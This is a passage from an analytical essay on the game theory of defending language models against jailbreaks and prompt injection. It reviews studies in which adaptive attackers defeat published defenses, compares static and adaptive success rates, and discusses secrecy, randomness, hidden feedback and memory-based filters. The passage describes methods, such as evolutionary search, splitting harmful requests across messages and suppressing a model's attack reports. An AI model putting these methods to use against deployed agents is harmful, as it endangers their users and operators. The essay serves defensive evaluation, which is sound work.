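Whether this is positive doesn't depend on m. The company's own testing would still win some races, but only fast repair could deter anyone. An attacker who rents computing by the hour, or pays per query and can stop at any time, seems closer to this version.

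### Leading a conversation turn by turn

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, by Zhengye Han and Quanyan Zhu, applies the leader-follower form on a smaller scale, to a single conversation. At each turn, the defending model commits to a reply, which may accept, refuse or redirect the request. The attacker sees the reply and then writes the next prompt. If the conversation ends in a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

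In principle, the defender can solve this game by backward induction, starting from the last possible turn and working back to the present one. This can change which reply looks best now. Redirecting a suspicious request avoids an immediate jailbreak, but it keeps the conversation going and may give the attacker material for a better follow-up. A defender who looks several turns ahead may therefore prefer to refuse.

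The model assumes perfect information, meaning that both sides see every earlier prompt and reply. It also assumes that the attacker has exactly one best response to each reply and that the defender can work out what it is. But seeing the replies is not the same as seeing the rule that produces them. Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, notes that a follower may observe the leader's mixed strategy in theory, but in practice more often sees only an action drawn from it. (That paper calls the jailbreaking user the leader.)

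The defender cannot deter attacks in this game. The payoffs are zero-sum and the attacker loses nothing by sending another prompt, so an attacker with any chance of success has no reason to stop. The defender still benefits from planning ahead.

Since nobody can list all possible prompts, Han and Zhu test an approximation called the Purple Agent, which simulates prompts an attacker might try next. It blocks new prompts that are close in meaning to any that have caused a jailbreak, in the simulation or the real conversation. They ran two attack programs against the model DeepSeek-V3 for 200 rounds, averaging over five runs. The defense cut the weaker program's jailbreaks from 54.4 to 13.3 and the stronger one's from 79.0 to 39.4, so the measured benefit depends a good deal on the attacker. The stronger program favors lines of attack that have already worked, but it doesn't deliberately look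 for prompts just different enough to avoid being blocked. An attacker who did might get more through. Even 39.4 jailbreaks in 200 rounds is about one in five, which offers little protection against an attacker who can keep sending prompts and needs only one success.

### Attackers who don't look, don't count the cost or hardly pay

Deterrence requires the attacker to see the commitment, and researchers have long debated how clearly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. In the monitoring game, suppose the attacker gets a report on whether the company is monitoring, and the report is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the attacker is certain that the company monitors, it will treat any report to the contrary as an error. The company could then stop monitoring without attracting attacks,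 so it would. The attacker can foresee this, so the outcome is again no monitoring and an attack.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's result holds only if players never randomize. If the company sometimes skips monitoring, the attacker has a reason to take the reports seriously. The paper shows that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

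Experiments favor their view. Huck and Müller had students play a similar game for five rounds, with 20 leaders at each level of noise. When 1 percent of the signals were wrong, the number of leaders who chose the Stackelberg action rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When 10 percent were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14. Noise discouraged leaders at first, but they learned that followers mostly responded to the signal anyway.

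A cost of observing the leader's action may reduce the value of commitment more than noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't observe it at all. An attacker who already expects good monitoring won't pay to check, which again tempts the defender to monitor less carefully. This result also has exceptions. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests in which the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

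An AI company's repair rate is probably harder for outsiders to observe than its filter. Anyone can probe a filter, but to estimate μ an attacker would have to watch how long known exploits survive, and companies often patch their models without saying so. Suppose the company in the table raises μ from 1 to 4, but the attacker doesn't notice and keeps searching at a rate of 0.5. Faster repair still shortens the average compromise time from 0.5 to 0.125, but it doesn't deter the attacker, so the compromise probability stays at 50 percent instead of falling to zero. A company that relies on deterrence therefore has a reason to publish its repair times and let outsiders verify them, even if it keeps other details of its defense secret.

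Some attackers see the commitment but don't change their behavior. A hobbyist may enjoy the search itself, and someone with a grudge may not calculate the odds. An attacker that searches at a rate of 2 regardless of the odds wins 80 percent of its races when m = 0.5, no matter how fast the repair is.

Attackers who do calculate can still differ widely in what they stand to gain. A company with mμ = 2 deters every attacker whose vr/c is 2 or less, but an attacker whose vr/c is 50 will search and succeed 80 percent of the time. The company also needs a fair idea of these numbers to know whom it deters. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the leader must know the follower's payoffs to compute its commitment, while the follower only needs to see what the leader has chosen.

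A very low cost of effort is the most serious problem, because it affects every attacker at once. In the last row of the table, with m = 0.5 and μ = 4, the attacker was just deterred. If the cost of effort falls to a tenth of its original value, vr/c rises from 2 to 20 and the probability of compromise rises from zero to 68 percent. If it falls to a hundredth, the probability is 90 percent. To restore deterrence, the company would have to raise the product of its two rates tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Attackers who can have a small language model write and test their prompts may well face costs this low.

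Deterrence is also less worthwhile when attacks are cheap. Let L be the company's loss per unit of compromise time. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the company's existing rates don't already deter the attacker, paying for full deterrence is optimal when an extra unit of discovery rate costs no more than Lc/(2vr), or when the cost of repair is below a similar limit. The first limit shrinks in proportion to c.

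In one of their numerical examples, which uses illustrative parameters not fitted to real attacks, deterrence is worth buying once c reaches 0.6. At c = 0.125, the best plan is to spend nothing extra on discovery and only fund repair, raising μ from 1 to 2.4. By their formula, the attacker then wins about 73 percent of the races, and the company accepts this and ends each compromise sooner.

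## What happened when jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses met attackers who adapted to them?

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, knowing how each one worked and free to keep trying, and succeeded against most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. But a test that gives the attacker the last move usually also gives it many more tries, so the increase combines the effects of move order and extra effort.

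### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

The 12 defenses work in four ways. Prompting defenses add text that marks off outside material or repeats what the user asked for. Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. The remaining two, MELON and Data Sentinel, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

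For each defense, the team chose the attack method it thought most likely to work. Gradient methods use the model's internals to improve an attack step by step. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In evolutionary search, a language model revises earlier attempts and a program keeps the promising ones, using up to 800 queries per target. The fourth method was an online contest with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

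Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks while reading text that an outsider has tampered with. Each target pairs a user's task with something the outsider wants done. Static attack success rates against two prompting defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, were as low as 1 percent, depending on the model. The evolutionary search succeeded against both on more than 95 percent of targets. Reinforcement learning defeated RPO, a prompting defense against jailbreaks, on 98 percent of targets, and the gradient method did so on 96 percent.

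Training models to resist attacks worked no better. Static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to ignore planted instructions, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded on every target against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense, and StruQ, another prompt-injection defense. They also succeeded on at least 90 percent of targets against three filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. PIGuard was the best filter, with attacks succeeding on 71 percent of targets.

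With a tolerance of 5 percent, MetaSecAlign's safety margin falls from +3 points to −91. Human attackers did even better than the programs. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 targets that both the contestants and the evolutionary search attacked, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This is partly because hundreds of people each started separately, while the search started only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75 percent.

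The same thing had already happened with image classifiers, where attackers using variants of known, simple methods regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defenses are now tested less well than image-classifier defenses were a decade ago, because testers rely on static tests and stock attack programs.

### Why the rates don't rank the defenses

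Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the 12 defenses by these numbers. They mostly tested each defense the way its designers had, so RPO's 98 percent measures models answering harmful requests, while PIGuard's 71 percent measures agents following an outsider's instructions. The attack methods also differed, and a defense that faced reinforcement learning might have done better or worse against the evolutionary search.

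Even where the benchmark, the model and the search are the same, the attack success rate leaves out what a defense costs its users. These are the results for Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, leaving out MELON:

| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Rise in points | Users' tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 70 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 71 | 75% |
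| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 74 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 68 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 62 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 75 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 71 | 39% |

PIGuard has the lowest attack success rate, but an agent that uses it completes only about half as many of its users' tasks as an undefended agent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage if somebody tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

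The undefended model's rate rose about as much as the others. It reached 100 percent and so could not have risen further, but OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini followed the same pattern without reaching that limit. Its rate rose from 0 to 75 percent with no added defense, and from 0 to between 47 and 81 percent depending on which of the six defenses in the table was used. Anyone who trusted the static test would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini didn't need a defense.

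So most of the rise can't come from attackers getting around the added defenses specifically. Some of it may still come from the order of moves, because an undefended model is also fixed before the attacker's search adapts to it.

The contest's success rates were much lower because the organizers divided successes by submissions, not by targets. With Prompt Sandwiching on one version of GPT-5 Mini, 0.2 percent of submissions succeeded. These rates also depend heavily on who took part. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, 23.8 percent of submissions succeeded against the PromptGuard filter, compared with 9.3 percent when there was no filter. This is probably because the two challenges attracted people with different skills or amounts of practice, not because the filter helped the attackers.

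### When designers attack their own defenses

Two teams that proposed new prompt-injection defenses in 2026 ran adaptive attacks themselves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, first tested seven existing defenses against five static and six adaptive attacks, and took the most successful attack of each kind for each defense. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these attacks succeeded on average 21.7 percent of the time when static and 41.8 percent when adaptive. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 11.5 points, from about 12 to 24 percent.

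These rises are smaller than those in Nasr and colleagues' tests, and they are hard to interpret. The static rates come from 420 cases, while the adaptive rates come from 40 that the team selected because the undefended model had already failed on them. That selection should push the adaptive rates up. The undefended Qwen model's worst rate also rose, from 46.2 to 57.5 percent, so 11 of the 20 points appear without any added defense. On Llama, 4.5 of the 11.5 points do.

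The adaptive attacks may also have been weak, which would lower the rates. By design, at least one old template had worked against the undefended model in each of the 40 cases. An attacker who knew which template to use would have succeeded in all 40, but the best adaptive attack on undefended Qwen succeeded in 57.5 percent. Four of the six attacks had limits of 80 to 260 queries per case.

The team's own defense, RETA, trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Its worst rate was 7.5 percent on Qwen (three of 40 cases) and 5 percent on Llama (two of 40). The Qwen result is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 20 percent.

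He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, report similar numbers for a different kind of defense. Before an agent acts, AttriGuard runs the agent again on a version of the outside text that contains no instructions, and it blocks any action that the second run doesn't support. No static attack succeeded. In the adaptive test, the attacker had a description of the defense, saw which actions it blocked, and could make 200 queries per case. The attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases (6.6 percent) on Gemini-2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 (9.8 percent) on Llama-3.3-70B.

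The team used stricter AttriGuard settings for this test than for its main static tests, so the two sets of results are for slightly different defenses. All the successful attacks had the same goal, getting the agent to visit a particular website, which can pass for a sensible step in many tasks. A benchmark with more goals of this kind would therefore make AttriGuard look worse.

Designers who attack their own defense know it well, but they have less reason than an outsider to keep going after the attack stalls. He, Zhu and colleagues, who designed AttriGuard, also attacked MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had already attacked it, so comparing the results gives a rough check on how strong the AttriGuard team's attack was. Both teams used the 70B model, AgentDojo and a similar evolutionary search, but He, Zhu and colleagues succeeded in 24.6 percent of cases and Nasr and colleagues in 96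 percent.

The AttriGuard team's smaller budget doesn't explain this gap. Half of Nasr and colleagues' successes against MetaSecAlign came within 37 queries, well under the 200 that the AttriGuard team allowed. The teams' different test cases may explain part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the quality of the search, such as how capable a model revises the failed attempts. The AttriGuard team's attack was not weak against every defense. Against MELON, the two teams' results were much closer, at 82 and 89 percent on different Gemini models. Still, a search that succeeded in a quarter of cases against MetaSecAlign, when another succeeded in nearly all, is limited evidence that a defense stops more than 90 percent of attacks. It would be much more convincing if an outside team tried as hard as Nasr and colleagues and still succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

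### One percent, a hundred times

An attacker can gain a great deal from extra tries without learning anything. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 63 percent in 100 tries, and 95 percent in 300 tries. To hold an attacker with 100 tries to a 5 percent chance of success, a company would need to reduce the chance per try to about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000.

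A small static test is therefore weak evidence about persistent attackers, even if nothing gets through. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard stopped the static attack on all of the roughly 80 AgentDojo targets. With 95 percent confidence, that result rules out only success rates above about 3.7 percent. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent tries would have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

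Real tries are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the attacker's success. If a filter always rejects a certain text, sending it again achieves nothing. Targets also differ in difficulty. Suppose each try has a 2 percent chance of success on half the targets and no chance on the rest. The average is still 1 percent per try, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded on about 43 percent of targets, rather than the 63 percent the formula gives. Using an average p always overstates the result when targets differ, because the attacker succeeds on the easy ones early and is left with the hard ones. Bans and patches also make later tries less likely to succeed. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

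The AttriGuard team's results show how far off it can be. They repeated their attacks on Gemini-2.5 Flash with 500 queries per case instead of 200. In this table, the middle column is the rate that the formula gives for 500 queries if every query has the same chance of success, with that chance set to match the result at 200. (PromptArmor asks a language model to delete planted instructions.)

| Defense | Measured at 200 queries | Formula at 500 | Measured at 500 |
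|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 84% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 58% | 31.1% |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 16% | 6.6% |

In all three rows, the extra 300 queries achieved far less than independent tries would have. He, Zhu and colleagues conclude that AttriGuard's low rate is not due to too small a budget. That seems right for this search, but a search that levels off may have stopped finding new attacks while weaknesses remain. Nasr and colleagues' search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. It broke 69 percent of the 29 shared targets, while people broke all of them.

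### Separating order from effort

A clean comparison holds the number of tries fixed and changes only what the attacker can see. Jain and colleagues, who presented their benchmark at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, did this in the memory test described earlier. With 15 tries each, attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles and those without it won none.

Both kinds of attacker acted after the defender had committed, but only those with memory could respond to what the defender did. The difference of 36 percentage points is therefore an estimate of how much attackers gain from seeing the defender's move, with effort held equal. The estimate is rough because the test covered only three scenarios, the true win rate without memory could be almost 10 percent, and in two of the 13 wins the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired.

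The full benchmark allows a second estimate, but a weaker one because it relies on only three first-round successes. Attackers won 3 of 945 battles in that round. If each of 15 tries had the same chance, they would win 4.7 percent of battles. They won 11.4 percent, so repetition would account for less than half of the wins and learning for the rest. But the true first-round rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9 percent, in which case 15 independent tries would win about 13 percent of battles without any learning.

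Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful sequences of attacks and replayed them word for word. The replays succeeded 67 percent of the time against the model they had originally beaten, and 12 percent of the time against the other two models. A replay is a static attack on its new target, so attacks seem to succeed much less often against a defender they were not fitted to. In one large exception, sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays. A third of the replays failed even against the original model, so success also depends partly on chance, and an attacker may gain by sending the same attack again.

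The number of tries doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort. With the same 15 rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 won 14.3 percent of its battles against another copy of itself, while GPT-5.4 won 2.9 percent against the same defender. Some of this gap may reflect willingness more than skill, because attacking models sometimes refuse to attack. All three attacking models together found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but took three times as many battles.

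Nasr and colleagues' results do not allow this division, because their static test on AgentDojo used a single template, while their search had up to 800 tries and saw the result of each. Separating the effect of more tries from the effect of feedback would have required a search with 800 tries and no feedback.

Arithmetically, more attempts alone could explain the rise in successful attacks on MetaSecAlign. At its static rate of 2 percent, there would be a 53 percent chance that at least one of 37 independent tries succeeded. The search had succeeded on about 48 percent of its targets after 37 queries. Feedback may still have mattered, because someone would have had to write 37 new attacks as good as the template, and the search may have needed feedback to do that. But the jump from 2 to 96 percent does not by itself measure the advantage of moving last.

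Whether the attacks succeeded through repetition or learning shouldn't affect a company's decision to rely on MetaSecAlign, because real attackers can also try 37 times. It does affect what the company should do next. Limiting the number of tries will help if repetition accounts for most of the successes, but if learning does, it may be better to give attackers less to learn from.

In compute-aware evaluation, testers report the attack success rate at several levels of effort instead of one, which makes it easier to judge how much limiting attackers' effort would help. Jain and colleagues' pooled rate was 0.3 percent after one round, 3.7 percent after three, 9.0 percent after ten and 11.4 percent after fifteen. If a company could cut attackers off after three rounds, their success rate would be about a third of the rate after fifteen, provided that they couldn't open new accounts.

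So far, testers mostly count queries, which is convenient but ignores large differences between them. A query that a strong model has revised after long reasoning costs more than one from a stock program, and is probably more useful to the attacker. Jain and colleagues did not record what their model calls cost, and Nasr and colleagues leave to future work the question of how cheaply such attacks could be made.

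### Is the attacker in these tests realistic?

He, Zhu and colleagues call their adaptive attacker unlikely in the real world and include it only as a stress test. It knows the defense and the user's exact task, and it watches the agent work. Their "realistic attacker" has none of this information and has to write text that works on many systems at once. A company might add that no attacker has unlimited computing power to use against its chatbot.

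Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense is effective, not how hard it is to break. They therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle and also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They accept that a defense can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it is beyond current technology. A defense that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet their standard.

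The reply is persuasive about computing power, partly because the AgentDojo attacks needed so little of it. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. Each query involved a capable attacking model, but a single determined person could manage this.

The reply is less helpful to a company that expects mostly casual attackers, because a defense that can be broken can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. Jain and colleagues found that adding one paragraph telling the model to distrust later text that contradicts the main task cut successful attacks from 110 to 70 in 270 battles. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios where the attacker falsely claimed authority, but made no difference in one where the attacker tried to get another user's password. The attackers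 in that experiment could adapt, but had far fewer tries than the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

The objection that adaptive attackers are unrealistic is stronger when it concerns what the attacker can see, but then it applies mainly to prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who chooses the task, reads every answer and can try again. Any persistent user can adapt this way, so a jailbreak test that leaves out adaptive attackers is unrealistic.

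Someone who plants instructions in a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask, and may never find out whether the attack worked. But if anyone can buy the agent, the attacker can practice on a private account and plant whatever worked there. Jain and colleagues' replays of saved attacks give some idea of how well this practice carries over. The attacks succeeded in 67 percent of replays on the same model. On a different model, the rate ranged from under 3 percent to 72 percent, depending on which two models were involved. The replays kept the task the same, so an attacker who has to guess the task would probably do worse. An adaptive success rate may therefore overstate the risk from prompt injection, but a static rate of zero probably understates it by more.

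Some prompt-injection defenses leave attackers much less room to adapt. In CaMeL, for example, the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, so the text can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left defenses of this type out of their search tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. But the agent also can't change its plan in response to what it reads. In He, Zhu and colleagues' tests on Gemini-2.5 Flash, CaMeL stopped every static attack. When there was no attack, the agent completed 38 percent of its users' tasks with CaMeL, compared with 58 percent with no defense.

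## Can secrecy or randomness cancel the advantage of moving last?

Secrecy can cancel part of the advantage for as long as the secret lasts. If an attacker acts after the defender but can't see what the defender chose, then in game terms the two sides move at the same time. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with information sets, which are groups of situations that a player can't tell apart and must therefore treat alike. If a company secretly picks defense D1 or D2 at random, both outcomes belong to the same information set for the attacker. This is why the hidden draw in the earlier example held the attacker's success rate to 41.8 percent, compared with 67.3 percent when the attacker saw each draw.

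Hiding the choice doesn't make the defender the last mover. With the same two defenses, a company that could respond to the attack would hold it to 20 percent. How long the benefit lasts depends on what the company hides:

- **A secret design.** Outsiders don't know which defense is running or how it works. If they find out, the company needs a new defense.
- **A secret key.** The design is public, but it uses a value, such as a code word, that the attacker doesn't know. The company can replace the key if it leaks.
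- **A fresh random draw.** The system chooses again for each query, so there is no lasting secret to steal.
- **Hidden feedback.** The attacker may know the whole defense but doesn't learn whether an attempt worked, which makes it hard to search for a best response.

### What it was worth to know MELON's design

Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped a defense when they attacked MELON, which guards against prompt injection. MELON runs an agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If an action appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to planted instructions. On Llama-3.3-70B, their evolutionary search succeeded on 76 percent of targets without knowledge of the defense and on 95 percent with full knowledge of the MELON paper and code.

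With no defense, the same search succeeded on every target. MELON stopped attacks on 24 percent of targets when its design was secret and on 5 percent when it was known, so most of its protection came from secrecy. But with a tolerance of 30 percent, secrecy only improves the safety margin from −65 points to −46. The benchmark's static attack succeeded on 23 percent of targets, so searching raised the success rate by 53 points even when the attacker knew nothing about MELON.

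The 19-point difference is uncertain. If both rates come from the team's usual 80 scenarios, sampling error alone means the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points, and the search results also vary considerably from run to run. The informed attacker also learned both the design and the wording of the dummy task. A test that followed Kerckhoffs's principle would have revealed the design but used a new dummy task, which would show how much protection remains when only the wording, which serves as the key, is secret.

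Human attackers also succeeded without knowing the defense's design. The organizers of the team's contest hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that defenses might be running, yet participants produced 69 successful attacks on MELON. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

The team also defeated Data Sentinel, which asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. However, the attack program scored each attempt partly by how likely that model was to repeat the word, which an outsider who didn't know the word couldn't have calculated. The result is therefore good evidence that the mechanism can fail, but only weak evidence of how well the secret would protect it.

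### Hiding which model answers

A company that runs several models could send each request to one of them without telling the user which. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, estimate what an attacker loses by not knowing. They used 1,342 recorded runs of undefended agents on five models, with instructions planted to make the agent leak data. Their simulated attackers chose from three to six ready-made attack templates per model, based on half of the repeated runs, and the study measured success on the other half. A generic attacker had to use one template for all five models, while a targeted attacker could choose a different one for each.

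The generic attacker succeeded 70.2 percent of the time and the targeted one 80.6 percent. This gap can't be taken as the difference between a hidden draw and a visible one, because the runs were not spread evenly over the experimental conditions. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore used matched runs to compare the targeted attacker with a fixed template, which had done almost exactly as well as the generic attacker. The targeted attacker's advantage shrank from about 10 points to 1.3, with a 95 percent interval from −3.6 to 8.2. Other ways of matching and weighting the runs gave different answers, so the study doesn't establish that knowing the model makes attacks succeed more often.

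A second finding was more robust. When the attacker knew it was facing GPT-5.4, the share of runs in which that model visibly recognized the planted instructions fell from 22.6 to 3.0 percent. Of the other four models, three never flagged anything under either attacker, and the fourth showed no such drop. A company that relies on GPT-5.4 to report attacks should therefore assume that an informed attacker can suppress most of those reports.

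These attackers could only choose among existing templates, and the test runs repeated the same tasks with the same kind of harm. An attacker who could write new text for each model might gain much more from knowing which model would receive it.

### Fresh draws and kept draws

Drawing new randomness for each query leaves no lasting secret to discover, but it gives a persistent attacker a new chance with every try. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. Suppose an image classifier adds random noise to each picture and mislabels a certain altered picture 10 percent of the time. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, an attacker who submits that picture 20 times has about an 88 percent chance of causing at least one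 error. If the defender instead draws the noise once and reuses it, the classifier always gives the same answer for that picture, so repeated submissions don't raise the chance of an error above 10 percent.

The team tested the idea on three randomized defenses for image classifiers. One of them, randomized smoothing, takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture. Against repeated tries, it did worse with fresh noise than with fixed noise at every setting tested. The team then used stronger attacks that follow gradients. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to two of the defenses at normal settings. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a second model. Fixing its noise lowered its accuracy from 88 to 67 percent, but alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83 percent. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the strength of these defenses doesn't come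 from randomness, though the DiffPure result suggests that a little variation can help.

Drawing a defense at random once and then keeping it has its own weakness when the attacker can vary the attack. Suppose the company in the earlier example uses D1 with probability 4/11 and the attacker gets five attempts, which are independent once the defense is drawn. The table gives the attacker's chance of at least one success.

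| Attacker's five attempts | Fresh draw each time | One draw kept throughout |
|---|---|---|
| A1 every time | 93% | 78% |
| A2 every time | 93% | 79% |
| A1 three times, A2 twice | 93% | 96% |

Keeping the same randomly drawn defense for every attempt helps the company against an attacker who repeats one attack, because that attack may be the wrong one for that defense. It slightly hurts against an attacker who tries both attacks, since one of them will suit whichever defense the company drew. Attackers can easily vary the wording they send to a language model, so the advice to avoid randomness in image classifiers applies only partly to language models. With five attempts, neither keeping the defense nor redrawing it comes near meeting a tolerance of 30 percent, and the company would gain more by limiting attempts.

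### Hiding whether an attack worked

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* includes a test in which the attacker lost part of its feedback. Several copies of Gemini 3.8 Flash searched together for attacks and received a score for each attempt, with partial credit for near misses. In one version they could also read the defending model's reasoning, and in the other they couldn't. These are the shares of 100 scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 150 queries:

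| Defending model | Reasoning visible | Reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8% | 0% |

Hiding the reasoning seems to have helped the two newest models, while the 2-point differences for the others could easily be chance. But Gemini 4 Argon's result rose from zero to the 13 percent reported earlier when a better attacker, made up of copies of the model itself, ran the search with the reasoning still hidden. The test doesn't show how an attacker would do without feedback, because the attacker always received a score.

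Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, describes a defense that withholds the usual sign of failure. It strips less trusted text down to plain facts before the main model, Gemma 4 26B, uses it, and it never refuses. An attacker whose instructions have been removed just gets an ordinary answer. (A separate program controls what actions the system may take, and Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't change its decisions. The attack success rates here are only about the text of the answers.)

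To test the defense, Shkolnikov used a second Gemma model as the attacker, with 30 scenarios for each kind of access and a limit of ten attempts. A white-box attacker with a reconstructed copy of the defense succeeded in four of 30 scenarios (13 percent), and so did an attacker that saw only the outputs. With samples this small, the true rates could differ by about 17 points in either direction, so the equal results don't show that knowing the defense gives no advantage.

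The test doesn't measure the effect of hiding feedback either, because Shkolnikov gave the output-only attacker a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether each attempt had worked. Shkolnikov argues that a real attacker without such a judge could do no better, so the reported rate is conservative. That is fair for this attacker, but the test doesn't show how much worse it would have done without the judge. The difference might have been small, because successful attacks changed the task or format of the answer, for example by turning it into a translation or a haiku, which anyone who can read the answer would notice.

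Feedback may help an attacker more than knowledge of the design. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which tested both in medical systems where several AI agents work together, reports that three attacks written with knowledge of its defense succeeded in 3 to 14 percent of cases. An attacker who didn't know about the defense, but could rewrite its text after each answer, succeeded in 27 to 35 percent. The comparison isn't controlled, because the second attacker counted as successful if any of its attempts worked, and it was also the more successful attacker when there was no defense. Still, telling a tester how a defense works doesn't replace letting the tester learn from the replies.

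### What the defender can't see

A defender also has to see a move to respond to it. La Malfa and colleagues study what they call sequential mosaic attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into several messages that are each harmless alone. A filter that judges each message alone can't take the earlier ones into account, so the defender loses some of the advantage of moving last even though it replies after every message.

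The paper proves that such a filter is weaker than one that remembers the conversation. Suppose an honest user needs a message answered, but the same answer would complete a harmful set of answers in another conversation. The filter receives the same message in both cases, so it has to allow an answer with the same probability, a. The chance of harm in the second conversation is then also a. The filter can reduce that chance to zero only by never allowing an answer, which also denies the honest user the answer they need.

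The defender needs a running record that keeps whatever might matter later, however old it is. Remembering only the last ten messages isn't enough in general, because the attacker can put ten irrelevant messages between the pieces. La Malfa and colleagues call this record a watchman. They prove that a defender with an exact watchman can prevent all harm and still help honest users, provided that refusing everything is always safe, that honest users never need an answer that could lead to harm, and that one reply can serve all honest users whose records are identical.

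The watchman may not need much memory. In the paper's worst-case example, a watchman that tracks m pieces needs 2^m different states, but it can record its current state in m bits. Judging the pieces may take far more computation. If any subset of 20 remembered items might be the harmful one, with no pattern to guide the search, an exact check could take about a million tests. If adding items never makes a harmful collection harmless, one test of the whole collection is enough. Mistakes also add up over a conversation. If the watchman misses at most 1 percent of dangerous moments at each turn, the paper's upper bound on the chance of harm over 20 turns is 20 percent.

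The paper's experiments train attackers and defenders against each other but don't compare defenders with and without memory. Jain and colleagues did compare them in their benchmark, though not for mosaic attacks specifically, and memory helped the defending model. Even a perfect record of one conversation wouldn't reveal an attacker who spreads the pieces of an attack over several accounts, unless the company can link those accounts.

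### When should secrecy count?

The case for counting secrecy is that real attackers often lack the details that testers receive. If a company wants to know how often it will be attacked successfully, a test that reveals everything may give too high a rate. Let q be the share of attacks by people who know the secret. The overall attack success rate is then

(1 − q) × (rate without the secret) + q × (rate with it).

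For MELON on Llama, this is 76 + 19q percent, where q is the share of attackers who know the design. Even if nobody knows it, the result is far above a tolerance of 30 percent. For Gemini 4 Argon against the weaker attacker, it is 8q percent, where q is the share of attackers who can read its reasoning. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the company passes if that share is below about 62 percent. So secrecy is most likely to change the verdict when the defense is fairly strong.

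The argument against secrecy is that q can change suddenly for everyone, because one person who learns the secret can publish it. Models are also bad at keeping secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all eventually revealed every secret in their instructions to an attacker who kept adapting, and the first two did so within ten rounds. A company that puts a secret key in a model's instructions should expect it to leak too.

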